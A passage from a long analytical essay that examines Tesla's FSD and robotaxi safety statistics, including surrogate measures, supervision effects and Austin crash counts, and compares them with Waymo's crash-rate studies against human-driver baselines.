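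Tesla also ran more than 230,000 scenario tests in six cities and reports no safety-critical events. Each roundabout, crossing or traffic light along a fixed route counted as a test, and the car passed if the safety driver did not have to intervene. All the tests came from 611 drives covering about 23,000 kilometres. Repeating a junction dozens of times is useful for finding faults, but it covers fewer situations than testing dozens of different junctions. Tesla calculated its narrow confidence intervals as if every pass were independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

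The file lists about 2,270 failed tests, or one for every ten kilometres driven. This isn't a typical rate, because some interventions may have been counted as several failures and Tesla chose difficult routes. The failures still show how much a supervised test depends on the supervisor.

### Hard braking, horns and indicators

Because Tesla had so few European collisions to count, it turned to surrogate measures. Its file covers automatic emergency braking, harsh acceleration and braking, hard cornering, horn use and indicator use. Surrogates solve the problem of small numbers. FSD cars had 142 major collisions on North American highways from January to October 2025, but 37,287 automatic emergency brakings. The simple Poisson formula gives the braking rate to within about 1%, but the collision rate only to within about 16%.

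The surrogate is useful only if it predicts crashes. Tesla cites research linking hard braking and sharp cornering to crashes, and it has some evidence of its own. It scores its insurance customers with a formula fitted to more than 22 billion miles of fleet data. In Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, each extra point of hard braking raises the predicted number of collisions by about 24%. But the score covers only manual driving, not miles with FSD on. A person may brake hard because they are inattentive or follow too closely, while software may brake hard, or avoid doing so, for different reasons.

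Tesla's North American data include both emergency braking and collisions, so they allow a direct check. The table shows how much lower FSD's rates of both were than those of manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

| Road class | Emergency braking | Minor collisions | Major collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 73% lower | 52% lower | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 80% lower | 59% lower | 69% lower |
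| Urban collector | 81% lower | 52% lower | 50% lower |
| Local access | 84% lower | 48% lower | 40% lower |

Emergency braking rates exaggerate FSD's advantage on every class of road and rank the roads incorrectly by the size of that advantage. With FSD, emergency braking fell most on local streets, but collisions fell least there. On those streets, manually driven cars had 344 emergency brakings for every major collision and cars on FSD had only 94, so each emergency braking under FSD corresponded to nearly four times as many major collisions. European customers' data also exaggerate the advantage, with 13.8 times fewer emergency brakings under FSD but only 4.1 times fewer collisions.

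The other measures are even weaker. Off the highway in North America, cars on FSD used their indicators slightly less than manually driven cars, yet crashed about half as often. Tesla concedes that only the driver can sound the horn, so fewer honks may just mean that a supervising driver has less to react to.

The seven traffic-safety researchers consulted by Reuters made similar objections in October 2026. As Claims Journal reported, they considered honking and indicator use poor signs of crash danger. They thought hard braking was a better proxy, but said its relation to crash rates isn't well established. They also said Tesla's European test mileage was too small to compare crash rates, and questioned the use of professional drivers, who know the system much better than customers do. Tesla has not sought outside peer review of the data or method.

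The choice of drivers matters because Tesla compared its employees with ordinary owners. Tesla argues that its engineers are suitable because they intervene as little as possible, so the measurements reflect the software. That is a fair defence of the test as a measure of how smoothly FSD drives. But when customers use FSD, it depends on their supervision, and a test with trained employees doesn't show how well customers supervise.

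The researchers' criticism of the sample size applies to the engineering fleet, not to the collision data from European customers or the much larger North American study. Their objection that Tesla has not shown that FSD prevents fatal crashes applies to all three.

### Errors that more miles can't fix

Extra miles reduce random error. The margin of error falls with the square root of the number of crashes, so four times as many crashes halve it. But extra miles don't remove confounding. If drivers keep FSD off in bad weather, the resulting bias doesn't shrink as the miles add up.

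In the earlier example of drivers avoiding bad conditions, software with no effect on safety looked 21% safer. Suppose Tesla compared such software with a very large manual fleet. After about 70 major collisions under FSD, Tesla would have a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit that didn't exist. After 300, the chance would be about 98%.

At one major collision per 5.3 million miles, 70 collisions take about 370 million miles, which Tesla's customers were driving in less than three weeks in early 2026. At that scale, almost any bias becomes statistically significant. The tiny p-values in Tesla's file, which give the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference, rule out luck but not a difference in how people use the system. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes how the Dutch regulator had its own data experts review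 the statistics, but such a review could not remove this kind of bias.

### Miles driven by older software

RAND's calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test, but Tesla keeps changing FSD. On urban collectors, the major collision rate fell from 0.67 per million miles in 2024 to 0.38 in 2025, after Tesla released version 13. Pooling both years gives 0.43, which is too high for the newer software and much too low for the older.

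In Tesla's European tests, its engineering fleet had 683 emergency brakings per million miles on local streets, slightly more than the 654 for manually driven cars. Tesla said this result was imprecise partly because it moved from software version 13 to 14 during the tests. That caution is reasonable, but it applies equally to the favourable results from the same period.

Miles driven on older software versions are still useful evidence, since successive versions have much in common, but they are weak evidence about a new fault. If an update made the car misjudge a certain kind of junction, billions of safe miles on the previous version would not reveal it.

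According to Vasquez, Tesla says its European software differs substantially from the American version, so American miles may not apply fully in Europe either. RDW must approve each update in advance. If that keeps each version in use longer, the European record will be easier to interpret, even though it's much smaller.

Between February and November 2026, Tesla's worldwide total grew from the 8.2 billion miles reported by Drive Tesla Canada to 17.1 billion, or roughly 34 million miles a day. At that pace, a single version used by the whole fleet would need about eight months to accumulate 8 billion miles, or about sixteen months to reach the same precision if it halved the death rate. Tesla is unlikely to go that long without changing its software. Major collisions are much more frequent, and the fleet would have 96 of them in about fifteen days. Tesla could therefore publish a reasonably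 precise major collision rate for each widely used version within weeks of its release.

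## What does the record of a supervised car say about a car with no driver?

Even a precise crash rate for every version of FSD would describe a car with a person in the driver's seat, because someone sat there for every mile of Tesla's supervised record. Whenever that person braked in time to prevent a crash, no crash was recorded. Musk wants the car to drive without that person's supervision. According to The Next Web's *Musk says the 'acid test' for Tesla's self-driving is sleeping*, he has talked since 2014 of owners falling asleep in the car and waking up at their destination. Whether they would be safe depends on how much of the record is due to the software and how much is due to the driver.

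### How a good driver hides bad software

Let *e* be the number of times per mile that the software does something that would end in a major collision if nobody stepped in. Let *c* be the share of those failures that the driver catches. Leaving aside crashes that other road users cause,

crash rate with a driver = *e* × (1 − *c*)

crash rate without a driver = *e*

Suppose the software makes an error that would cause a major collision once every 50,000 miles, and drivers catch 99 of every 100 such errors. With a driver supervising, the car would go 5 million miles between major collisions, close to the 5.3 million that Tesla reported in February 2026. It would look more than twice as safe as a manually driven Tesla, which goes 2.2 million. Without the driver, the same car would have a major collision every 50,000 miles, 44 times as often as a manually driven Tesla.

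| Miles per serious software failure | Share the driver catches | Miles per major collision with the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 99% | 5 million |
| 50,000 | 98% | 2.5 million |
| 500,000 | 99% | 50 million |
| 500,000 | 90% | 5 million |
| 5 million | 0% | 5 million |

Three of the cars in the table have the same record of 5 million miles, although one has software a hundred times better than another's. A small lapse in attention also has a large effect on the record. A driver who catches 98% of failures instead of 99% has twice as many crashes. If the software becomes ten times better but the driver relaxes and catches only 90%, the record stays the same.

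By Tesla's figures, a manually driven Tesla goes 2.2 million miles between major collisions, and one using supervised FSD goes 5.3 million. FSD without a driver would therefore at least match the manually driven car only if drivers now prevent no more than about 58% of the major collisions the software would otherwise have. If other road users cause half of the crashes in the supervised record, and a supervisor can do little about those, the limit is about 74% of the rest.

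Nobody outside Tesla knows what share of driver takeovers prevent a major collision. The Next Web puts the average distance between interventions at around 25 miles, but people take over for many reasons, such as impatience or a missed turn. If one takeover in 2,000 prevented a major collision, the software alone would have a major collision every 50,000 miles. If only one in 200,000 did, it would have one every 5 million miles. Tesla could narrow this range by replaying a sample of takeovers in simulation and publishing how many would have ended in a major collision.

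Supervision can also cause crashes. A startled driver may grab the wheel and steer into the next lane, or override a safe manoeuvre. If the software became good enough, drivers could cause more crashes this way than they prevent, and the car would be safer without a driver. Tesla's supervised record is also compatible with FSD having reached that point, but is not evidence that it has.

### Watching a car that rarely fails

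People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. An FSD supervisor has a similar job, but the errors they need to catch may be thousands of miles apart.

The evidence on how attentive Tesla drivers are is mixed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded drivers on ordinary trips and reported in 2019 that they stayed alert enough to handle tricky moments on Autopilot. Two years later, another MIT team found that drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on. Both findings can be true, because drivers can look away more and still nearly always look up in time. NHTSA reviewed Autopilot crashes and found that an attentive driver would often have had five seconds or more to see the hazard.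 This is good evidence that inattention causes crashes in supervised cars, but we can't tell from crashes alone how often drivers are inattentive.

Tesla's best evidence on this point is its cabin-camera data, which showed signs of fatigue about a third as often per highway mile with FSD on. But the camera can miss fatigue, and some owners have learned to fool it. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes owners using sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves propped in front of the lens. NBC News had collected 43 videos of owners sleeping or distracted while the car drove, including 17 from 2026, and 13 citations issued to California drivers. One owner who sleeps while the system drives told NBC News that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away".

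Forty-three videos are very few for a fleet that drives more than 20 million miles a day on FSD, and they can't establish how common sleeping is. But even rare sleeping could matter. In the example with a serious failure every 50,000 miles, crashes would about double if drivers slept through one mile in a hundred and caught 99% of failures in the rest. The owner's remark also describes how *c* can fall as *e* improves.

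Tesla could fairly reply that a drowsy person will sometimes drive anyway, and that using FSD is then better than driving without it. Its cars prompt a driver who seems drowsy to "stay focused with FSD". Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, objected to the prompt in a letter to the US transportation secretary, writing that it raises "a fundamentally different safety question". He has a point, since the car offers FSD to someone it has just flagged as unfit to supervise it. The prompt might still save lives if the same person would otherwise drive without FSD, but Tesla hasn't published the comparison of drowsy drivers with FSD on and off that would be needed to know.

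### What the labelers saw

The strongest public evidence that drivers are catching serious failures comes from people who used to train the software. Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers, who had annotated video from customers' cars, and a former self-driving engineer. Two described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise pedestrians in a crosswalk. Two others recalled FSD cars nearly hitting children. Colleagues called one team, which worked on near-misses with pedestrians, the "trauma team".

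None of those near-misses counts as a crash, so Tesla records those miles as safe. The near-misses are also missing from the federal data, and Senator Markey's office gave that as a reason for NHTSA to collect reports of dangerous incidents that end without a collision. The labelers also saw failures that nobody caught, including a Tesla that did not brake on a freeway off-ramp and hit a concrete wall.

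The testimony is limited because Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla assigned clips to labelers because something in them needed attention. At 20 million miles a day, software that failed badly only once in 5 million miles would still produce four alarming clips every day. So the testimony establishes that drivers rescue the software from potentially fatal mistakes, but not how often. Seven labelers said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. Their opinion carries some weight because they watched it for a living, but they saw much more of its failures than of its uneventful miles.

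Two of the labelers also said that large screens in Tesla's Utah office displayed a more informative measure, the miles FSD drove between interventions. One said the figure "would go up and down like the stock market". That was before the Austin launch in June 2025, and Tesla has released better software since. But their account suggests that Tesla tracks the number outsiders most need and leaves it out of its safety report.

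### Fourteen crashes in Austin

The robotaxis are a more direct test, because Tesla has cautiously taken the driver out of some of them. Every robotaxi carried a monitor when the Austin service opened in June 2025. Rides without a monitor began on 22 January 2026, and Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said only "a few" cars were involved, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

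Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000. Tesla's figure for the average American driver was one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would mean three or four crashes over the same distance. Reports that Tesla later made public show a monitor aboard in every robotaxi crash up to March 2026, so the 57,000-mile figure is another combined record of software and people. The Next Web was wrong to call it the record of Tesla's "actual driverless fleet".

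Tesla at first redacted what happened in these crashes, as it still routinely does in its driver-assistance reports. In May 2026 it released the accounts of all 17 robotaxi crashes so far, which Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduced. In eight of them, someone else ran into the Tesla, usually from behind while it was stopped at a light or a stop sign. In another eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a parked tow truck or a curb. The other crash involved a dog that ran into the road and then ran off. Two people had minor injuries, and one of them sought medical evaluation.

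The accounts make the cars look much less dangerous than the bare count did. But it would be wrong to exclude the eight crashes that others caused without also removing such crashes from the human figure, since human drivers are often rear-ended too. Electrek also wondered whether the software's hesitancy makes such crashes more likely. In the crash that led to the medical evaluation, the robotaxi was creeping forward at 2 mph in a turning lane when an SUV hit it from behind.

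### The count without monitors

By late 2026 there was a record for cars with nobody supervising from inside. Motorhead counted 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, which is about one crash every 83,000 miles.

The mileage for the monitored cars is harder to estimate. Tesla had logged 2.5 million paid miles by July, 380,000 of them without a monitor, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. That leaves about 2.1 million monitored miles for the 19 crashes, or one crash per 110,000 miles. But the paid total seems to include rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla employees sit at the wheel, so the monitored robotaxis probably drove fewer miles per crash. Counting miles driven without a paying passenger would raise the figure.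 Estimates of the fleet's early mileage also differ. TechSpot put the total up to November 2025 at roughly 500,000 miles, while Gioino put it at 700,000. These distances are too uncertain to show whether removing the monitors made crashes more frequent.

Tesla's driverless cars crashed about half as often per mile in August and September as they had up to the end of July, though with so few crashes, luck could explain the improvement. Tesla announced 380,000 driverless miles on 22 July and 1 million in early September, as Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* reported. That suggests the nine crashes up to the end of July happened over perhaps 400,000 to 500,000 miles, and the fifteen in August and September over about 1.5 million. Motorhead concludes that the robotaxis are getting worse because crashes rose from three a month between May and July to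 nine in August and six in September, but the cars were also driving many more miles.

### The same tests that Tesla's figures had to pass

Like Tesla's headline, the critics' comparison counts different kinds of crashes on each side, but it makes Tesla look worse rather than better. Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with other people's tow-away crashes. The critics compare every robotaxi contact that Tesla reports to the government with collisions serious enough to register in other data. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists a pothole at 5 mph and an SUV at 0.4 mph among the reported incidents. Hardly anyone would report either to an insurer. Even an incident with a serious label may be minor. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* covers a September case in Dallas, classed as a minor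 injury with hospitalization, in which a robotaxi drove over a pothole at 29 mph and a rider later alleged having sought medical care.

The human figure of 229,000 miles is also uncertain. Tesla inferred it from its own fleet instead of counting American drivers' minor crashes. TechSpot gives one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one per 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. Those averages cover all roads, but the robotaxis have mostly stayed on city streets. In Tesla's November 2025 figures, the average American vehicle went 28% fewer miles between major collisions off the highway than on all roads. If the same holds for minor crashes, the 200,000 miles falls to about 145,000 off the highway.

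The table compares the robotaxis' crash rate with that of human drivers after each correction. A value of 2 means the robotaxis crash twice as often per mile.

| Comparison | Monitored cars, early count (14 crashes in 800,000 miles) | Cars without monitors (24 crashes in 2 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's figure of 229,000 miles | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 200,000 miles, including unreported crashes | 3.5 | 2.4 |
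| 145,000 miles, for city streets | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| The same, leaving out half the robotaxi crashes as trivial | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The last row rests on a judgement that about half of the 17 published accounts describe contacts a person would probably never report, such as a tire touching a curb at 2 mph or a pedicab brushing a mirror. But the 200,000-mile figure already allows for some unreported crashes, so leaving out half may go too far, and the fairest ratio probably lies between the last two rows. Chance adds more uncertainty, since twelve crashes in 2 million miles are compatible with anything from about 0.5 to 1.5 times the human rate.

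Neither "four times worse than humans" nor "ten times safer" holds up after the corrections. The driverless cars may be somewhat worse than people at avoiding minor city crashes, or about as good. These reports show no sign of the sevenfold advantage that Tesla advertises for its supervised cars.

### Remote drivers

A robotaxi without a monitor may still sometimes have a human driver. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. One operator in Houston was helping a Model Y out of a dead-end road when the car went onto a grassy slope and struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph (Electrek, *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, 2026).

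Electrek noted, and Loynds repeated, that every remote intervention in the crash reports had ended in a collision. That doesn't show how well remote operators drive, because an intervention that ends well never produces a crash report. Critics who overlook successful takeovers make remote operators look terrible, and the same mistake makes FSD look good when crashes in supervised cars are used to judge the software. Tesla doesn't publish how often its remote operators step in, so neither their success rate nor how often the software needs them is known. Motorhead found no crash in which a remote person was driving among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

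### Tesla's position

Elluswamy told investors in July that the robotaxis had gone 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". He added that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

Electrek countered with the 17 crashes in the federal files, which was unfair because all of those cars had monitors and Elluswamy was talking about cars without them. But his explanation was still wrong. Besides the tree stump, a robotaxi in Dallas hit a thin metal chain across a parking lot entrance in May, eight months after an Austin car had done the same thing. Both cars were moving when they hit the chains. Most people would probably agree with Tesla that hitting a chain at 5 mph isn't "notable". But repeatedly failing to detect a chain is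 the kind of error a monitor or an attentive owner would correct, and it would be notable if the next thin obstacle were a cable at neck height for a cyclist alongside.

The driverless miles are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Tesla's supervised record. If the software had a major failure every 50,000 miles, as in the example, it would have had about 40 major collisions in 2 million miles without a driver. Tesla reported 24 crashes of every kind, many of them trivial, so the robotaxi software must have major failures considerably less often than that in the places where it operates.

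Those places are few and well prepared. Reuters' sources said that Tesla filmed and annotated the Austin zone for months before the launch, and one former employee said the cars couldn't "get creative outside of that". The robotaxis also run a modified version of FSD. Musk has admitted that the Hardware 3 computer in roughly four million Teslas cannot drive unsupervised, although such cars presumably drove many of the miles in the supervised record. A robotaxi's month without incidents in Austin is therefore little evidence that an older Tesla could drive itself safely on an unfamiliar road.

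Two million miles are too few, however, to measure the rate of serious crashes. Manually driven Teslas have roughly 0.8 major collisions per million miles on town streets, so one or two would be normal over that distance, and none would not be very surprising. If Tesla's driverless cars had major collisions at half the rate of human drivers, they would need about 25 million miles on such streets to have a good chance of proving it. The fleet is growing fast enough that it could reach that distance, but the 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla announced in December may include monitored ones, and the crash counts stop in September.

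## What do Waymo's comparisons with human drivers show?

Waymo has driven far more miles than Tesla with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the miles for each place and the federal report number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can check its calculations. Musk's argument depends on driverless cars being safer than human drivers, and only Waymo has published a record large enough to check whether any are.

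### How Waymo builds its baseline

Tesla compares its cars with a US national average. Waymo bases its comparison on police crash reports and traffic counts from the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little so far.

Crash rates also vary within a county, and a taxi goes where its customers are, which is often the dense and crash-prone districts. Waymo therefore divides the map into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by its own mileage there:

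baseline = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

The definition of a crash has to match too. Driverless operators must report very minor contacts to the government, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore compares only crashes that are recorded fairly reliably for both its cars and human drivers, which are those involving an injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. It counts these crashes regardless of fault. To allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, Waymo divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious injury crashes, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse in those comparisons.

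Waymo also counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so a company that compared its own cars' crashes per mile with the national number of crashes per mile would look almost 1.8 times worse than it was.

### Results by type of crash

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest reduction. Those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent than among human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also less frequent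 by more than chance would explain, and no type was significantly more frequent. Waymo's researchers did the study and published it in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

The newest results cover nearly five times that distance. The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. The counts follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes, and the ranges don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

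| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag fired in the Waymo itself | 286 | 13 | 95% | 92–98% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Much of the gap again comes from intersections, where human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles and Waymo had 15. The smallest improvement is in front-to-rear collisions, which make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes and are 48% below the human rate.

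Waymo's cars don't seem to be hit from behind more often than cars driven by people, as might happen if they braked oddly. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), split rear-end crashes by which vehicle hit the other. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into cars driven by people, although the interval for that figure just includes no difference.

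### Claims by the people who were hit

Insurance claims are a useful check because people other than Waymo file them. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which people make against whoever they think caused the damage. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars drew 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Di Lillo and colleagues then extended the study to 25.3 million miles in four cities and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Liability claims probably make a car look safer if other drivers hit it more often than it hits them, which would explain why the reduction in injury claims is larger than the reduction in injury crashes.

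The longer study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, whereas Tesla's US average doesn't control for vehicle age. Waymo's reductions hardly changed, at 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims. The two sets of percentages imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims per mile than the average car. Because the percentages are rounded, the true differences could be anywhere from 7% to 29%.

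That is also modest evidence in Tesla's favour. The newness of Tesla's cars could explain all of FSD's remaining advantage over the average American vehicle only if new cars had about a third fewer airbag crashes. These claims suggest that newness makes a smaller difference, though they measure damage to other people rather than airbag deployments.

### Checks from outside the company

Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS also built their own baseline. They took 977 separate incidents involving driverless or test vehicles from the federal files and removed about a quarter, such as those on private land or with a human driving. All three authors then read the written accounts of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

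Waymo had 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same metropolitan areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, the paper is still a preprint, and the mileage figures come from Waymo. But Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage about threefold for its true crash rate to equal the human one. Eric Teoh said Waymo's cars have "lower crash rates than humans in the areas they operate", according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

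Other driverless companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate rates like these for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Jang used a language model to sort the federal reports from every operator into the categories police use, then compared the mix with a national sample of human crashes from 2021 to 2024. Turns across oncoming traffic made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human crashes, and single-vehicle crashes at most 56% as large a share. In serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while for human drivers the two are equal by definition.

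This agrees with the rate studies but can't replace them, because a fleet could have a reassuring mix of crash types and still crash far too often. The model also matched the structured federal records on crash type only 74% of the time, so Jang checked how much its errors could affect the results. The single-vehicle result held up well, but the result on turns was less robust.

Jang also measured two biases in the federal data. The first counts against robotaxis, because operators tow away their own cars for reasons unrelated to damage, such as a sensor knocked out of line. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. A tow-away rule like the one behind Tesla's US average would therefore be unfair to robotaxis. The second bias favours them. About half of the driverless cars in these crashes had nobody inside to injure, which accounts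 for roughly 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash hurts someone. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82% as its injury crashes, which is a good answer to the objection for the overall result.

### The San Francisco baseline

The human crash rate for San Francisco is the most uncertain number in these comparisons. Waymo puts it at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues found only 1.27 in San Francisco and 1.33 in Phoenix. Dividing their figures by 0.68, to allow for unreported crashes as Waymo does, gives 1.87 and 1.96. The two baselines then agree in Phoenix and nearly agree in Los Angeles, but Waymo's is 3.6 times as high in San Francisco.

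The two San Francisco figures most likely differ because the IIHS baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the crowded city. Waymo's figure is therefore probably more accurate, but it depends on the company's own weighting model and accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes expected in the table. With the lower IIHS figure for San Francisco, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 71% instead of 82%.

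Speed is another reason for caution. About half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and there was no mileage data by speed limit to correct for this. Neither baseline adjusts for time of day. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow.

### Is the question still open?

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Bloomberg, January 2026), the transport writer David Zipper interviewed researchers who were not ready to accept Waymo's case. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, objected that the company controls what data it releases and that its cars have mostly avoided faster roads. Koopman added that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates.

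Waymo disputed Liu's point by citing the crash and location data on its website. Its head of safety research, Trent Victor, pointed to the peer-reviewed papers and a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* described the evidence for that claim as staggering. Waymo's defenders now have the better case on crashes and injuries, partly because the IIHS study, published six months after Zipper's essay, met some of Liu's demand for an outside analysis.

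The comparison comes out differently for deaths. When Zipper wrote, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and had been in two fatal crashes, but had not directly caused either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than the average American's, which Zipper gave as one death per 80 million miles.

But Raifman's comparison uses two different measures. It counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo car, while the national figure divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in the same cities, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about three fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's two is fewer, but the difference is too small to show that Waymo is safer. The human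 rate also includes faster, deadlier roads than the streets Waymo usually drives on.

Victor agreed that the mileage was too small to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Waymo has since passed 250 million miles, but that would be enough only if nobody had died. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would take more than eight years to reach 2 billion, though the fleet is growing.

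Zipper's broader objection is that convenient robotaxis will add traffic. If they were 20% safer than people but increased total driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Waymo answers that, with crashes down by more than 80%, total driving would have to grow by over 80% before crashes rose. That calculation is wrong because the effect on crashes depends on how many robotaxi miles replace human-driven ones. A car with a fifth of the human crash rate reduces crashes as long as more than one in five of its miles replaces a human-driven mile. According to Koopman, Waymo's cars run empty for about half their miles in California. They might still easily exceed that share, but not if most of their riders would otherwise have taken a train.

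Others think the human average is too low a standard because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Streetsblog NYC makes that complaint in its headline, *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). Waymo says it cannot yet calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Failures without a collision

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Passing a stopped bus without hitting a child does not count as a crash, and the miles driven slightly lower the crash rate. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suspected that a flawed software update was the cause. Waymo did not address that directly, but Victor said the company tests every major update rigorously.

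Later that month a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped and jammed major intersections. Another Waymo carried its riders through a police scene where officers had their guns drawn. Waymos have also driven into floodwater. If a stalled robotaxi held up an ambulance, the delay would be a serious harm, but it would not appear in any of these tables.

An average crash rate is a poor guide to the danger of a fault in shared software or a citywide blackout, which can stop hundreds of self-driving cars at once, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes one at a time.

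Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, including those it allegedly helped cause, because police data would not list an untouched vehicle either. This keeps the two sides consistent, but it would hide a pattern of robotaxis making other people crash into each other.

Waymo's cars also get help from remote staff, who the company says give them extra information in unusual situations. The German auditing company TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's remote assistance programme follows industry practice, but Cummings objects that a safety claim should describe the human help behind it. Waymo's crash rates include that help, so they measure the safety of the whole service and don't show how the cars would do without it.

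### What Tesla can borrow from this

Waymo's record supports one part of Tesla's argument quite strongly, because it shows that driverless cars can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets in fair weather. The objection that software could never achieve this is probably wrong.

Waymo's results don't show that Tesla's software can drive more safely than humans. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to Waymo's own future cities. Waymo maps each city in detail before it opens there, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. Musk called Waymo's "very localized solutions" "quite fragile" in 2024, Reuters reported, so he can't easily cite Waymo's success as evidence for Tesla's approach.

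Waymo's good record in San Francisco did not predict how Cruise's cars would perform there. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, also ran Level 4 cars in the city. In October 2023, one of them dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a human driver had knocked her into its path. GM closed the company the following year.

The two companies' figures are most comparable for airbag deployments in their own cars. Waymo's airbags have deployed 13 times, about once every 20 million miles. Tesla reports 211 major collisions in 505 million miles of supervised FSD on urban collectors and local streets, or one every 2.4 million miles. Tesla also counts collisions that set off only the belt tensioners, and its cars drive in many more kinds of town, so the eightfold gap doesn't show which software is better. But the gap does count against assuming that Waymo's results apply to Tesla, especially since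 the Teslas had human drivers supervising.

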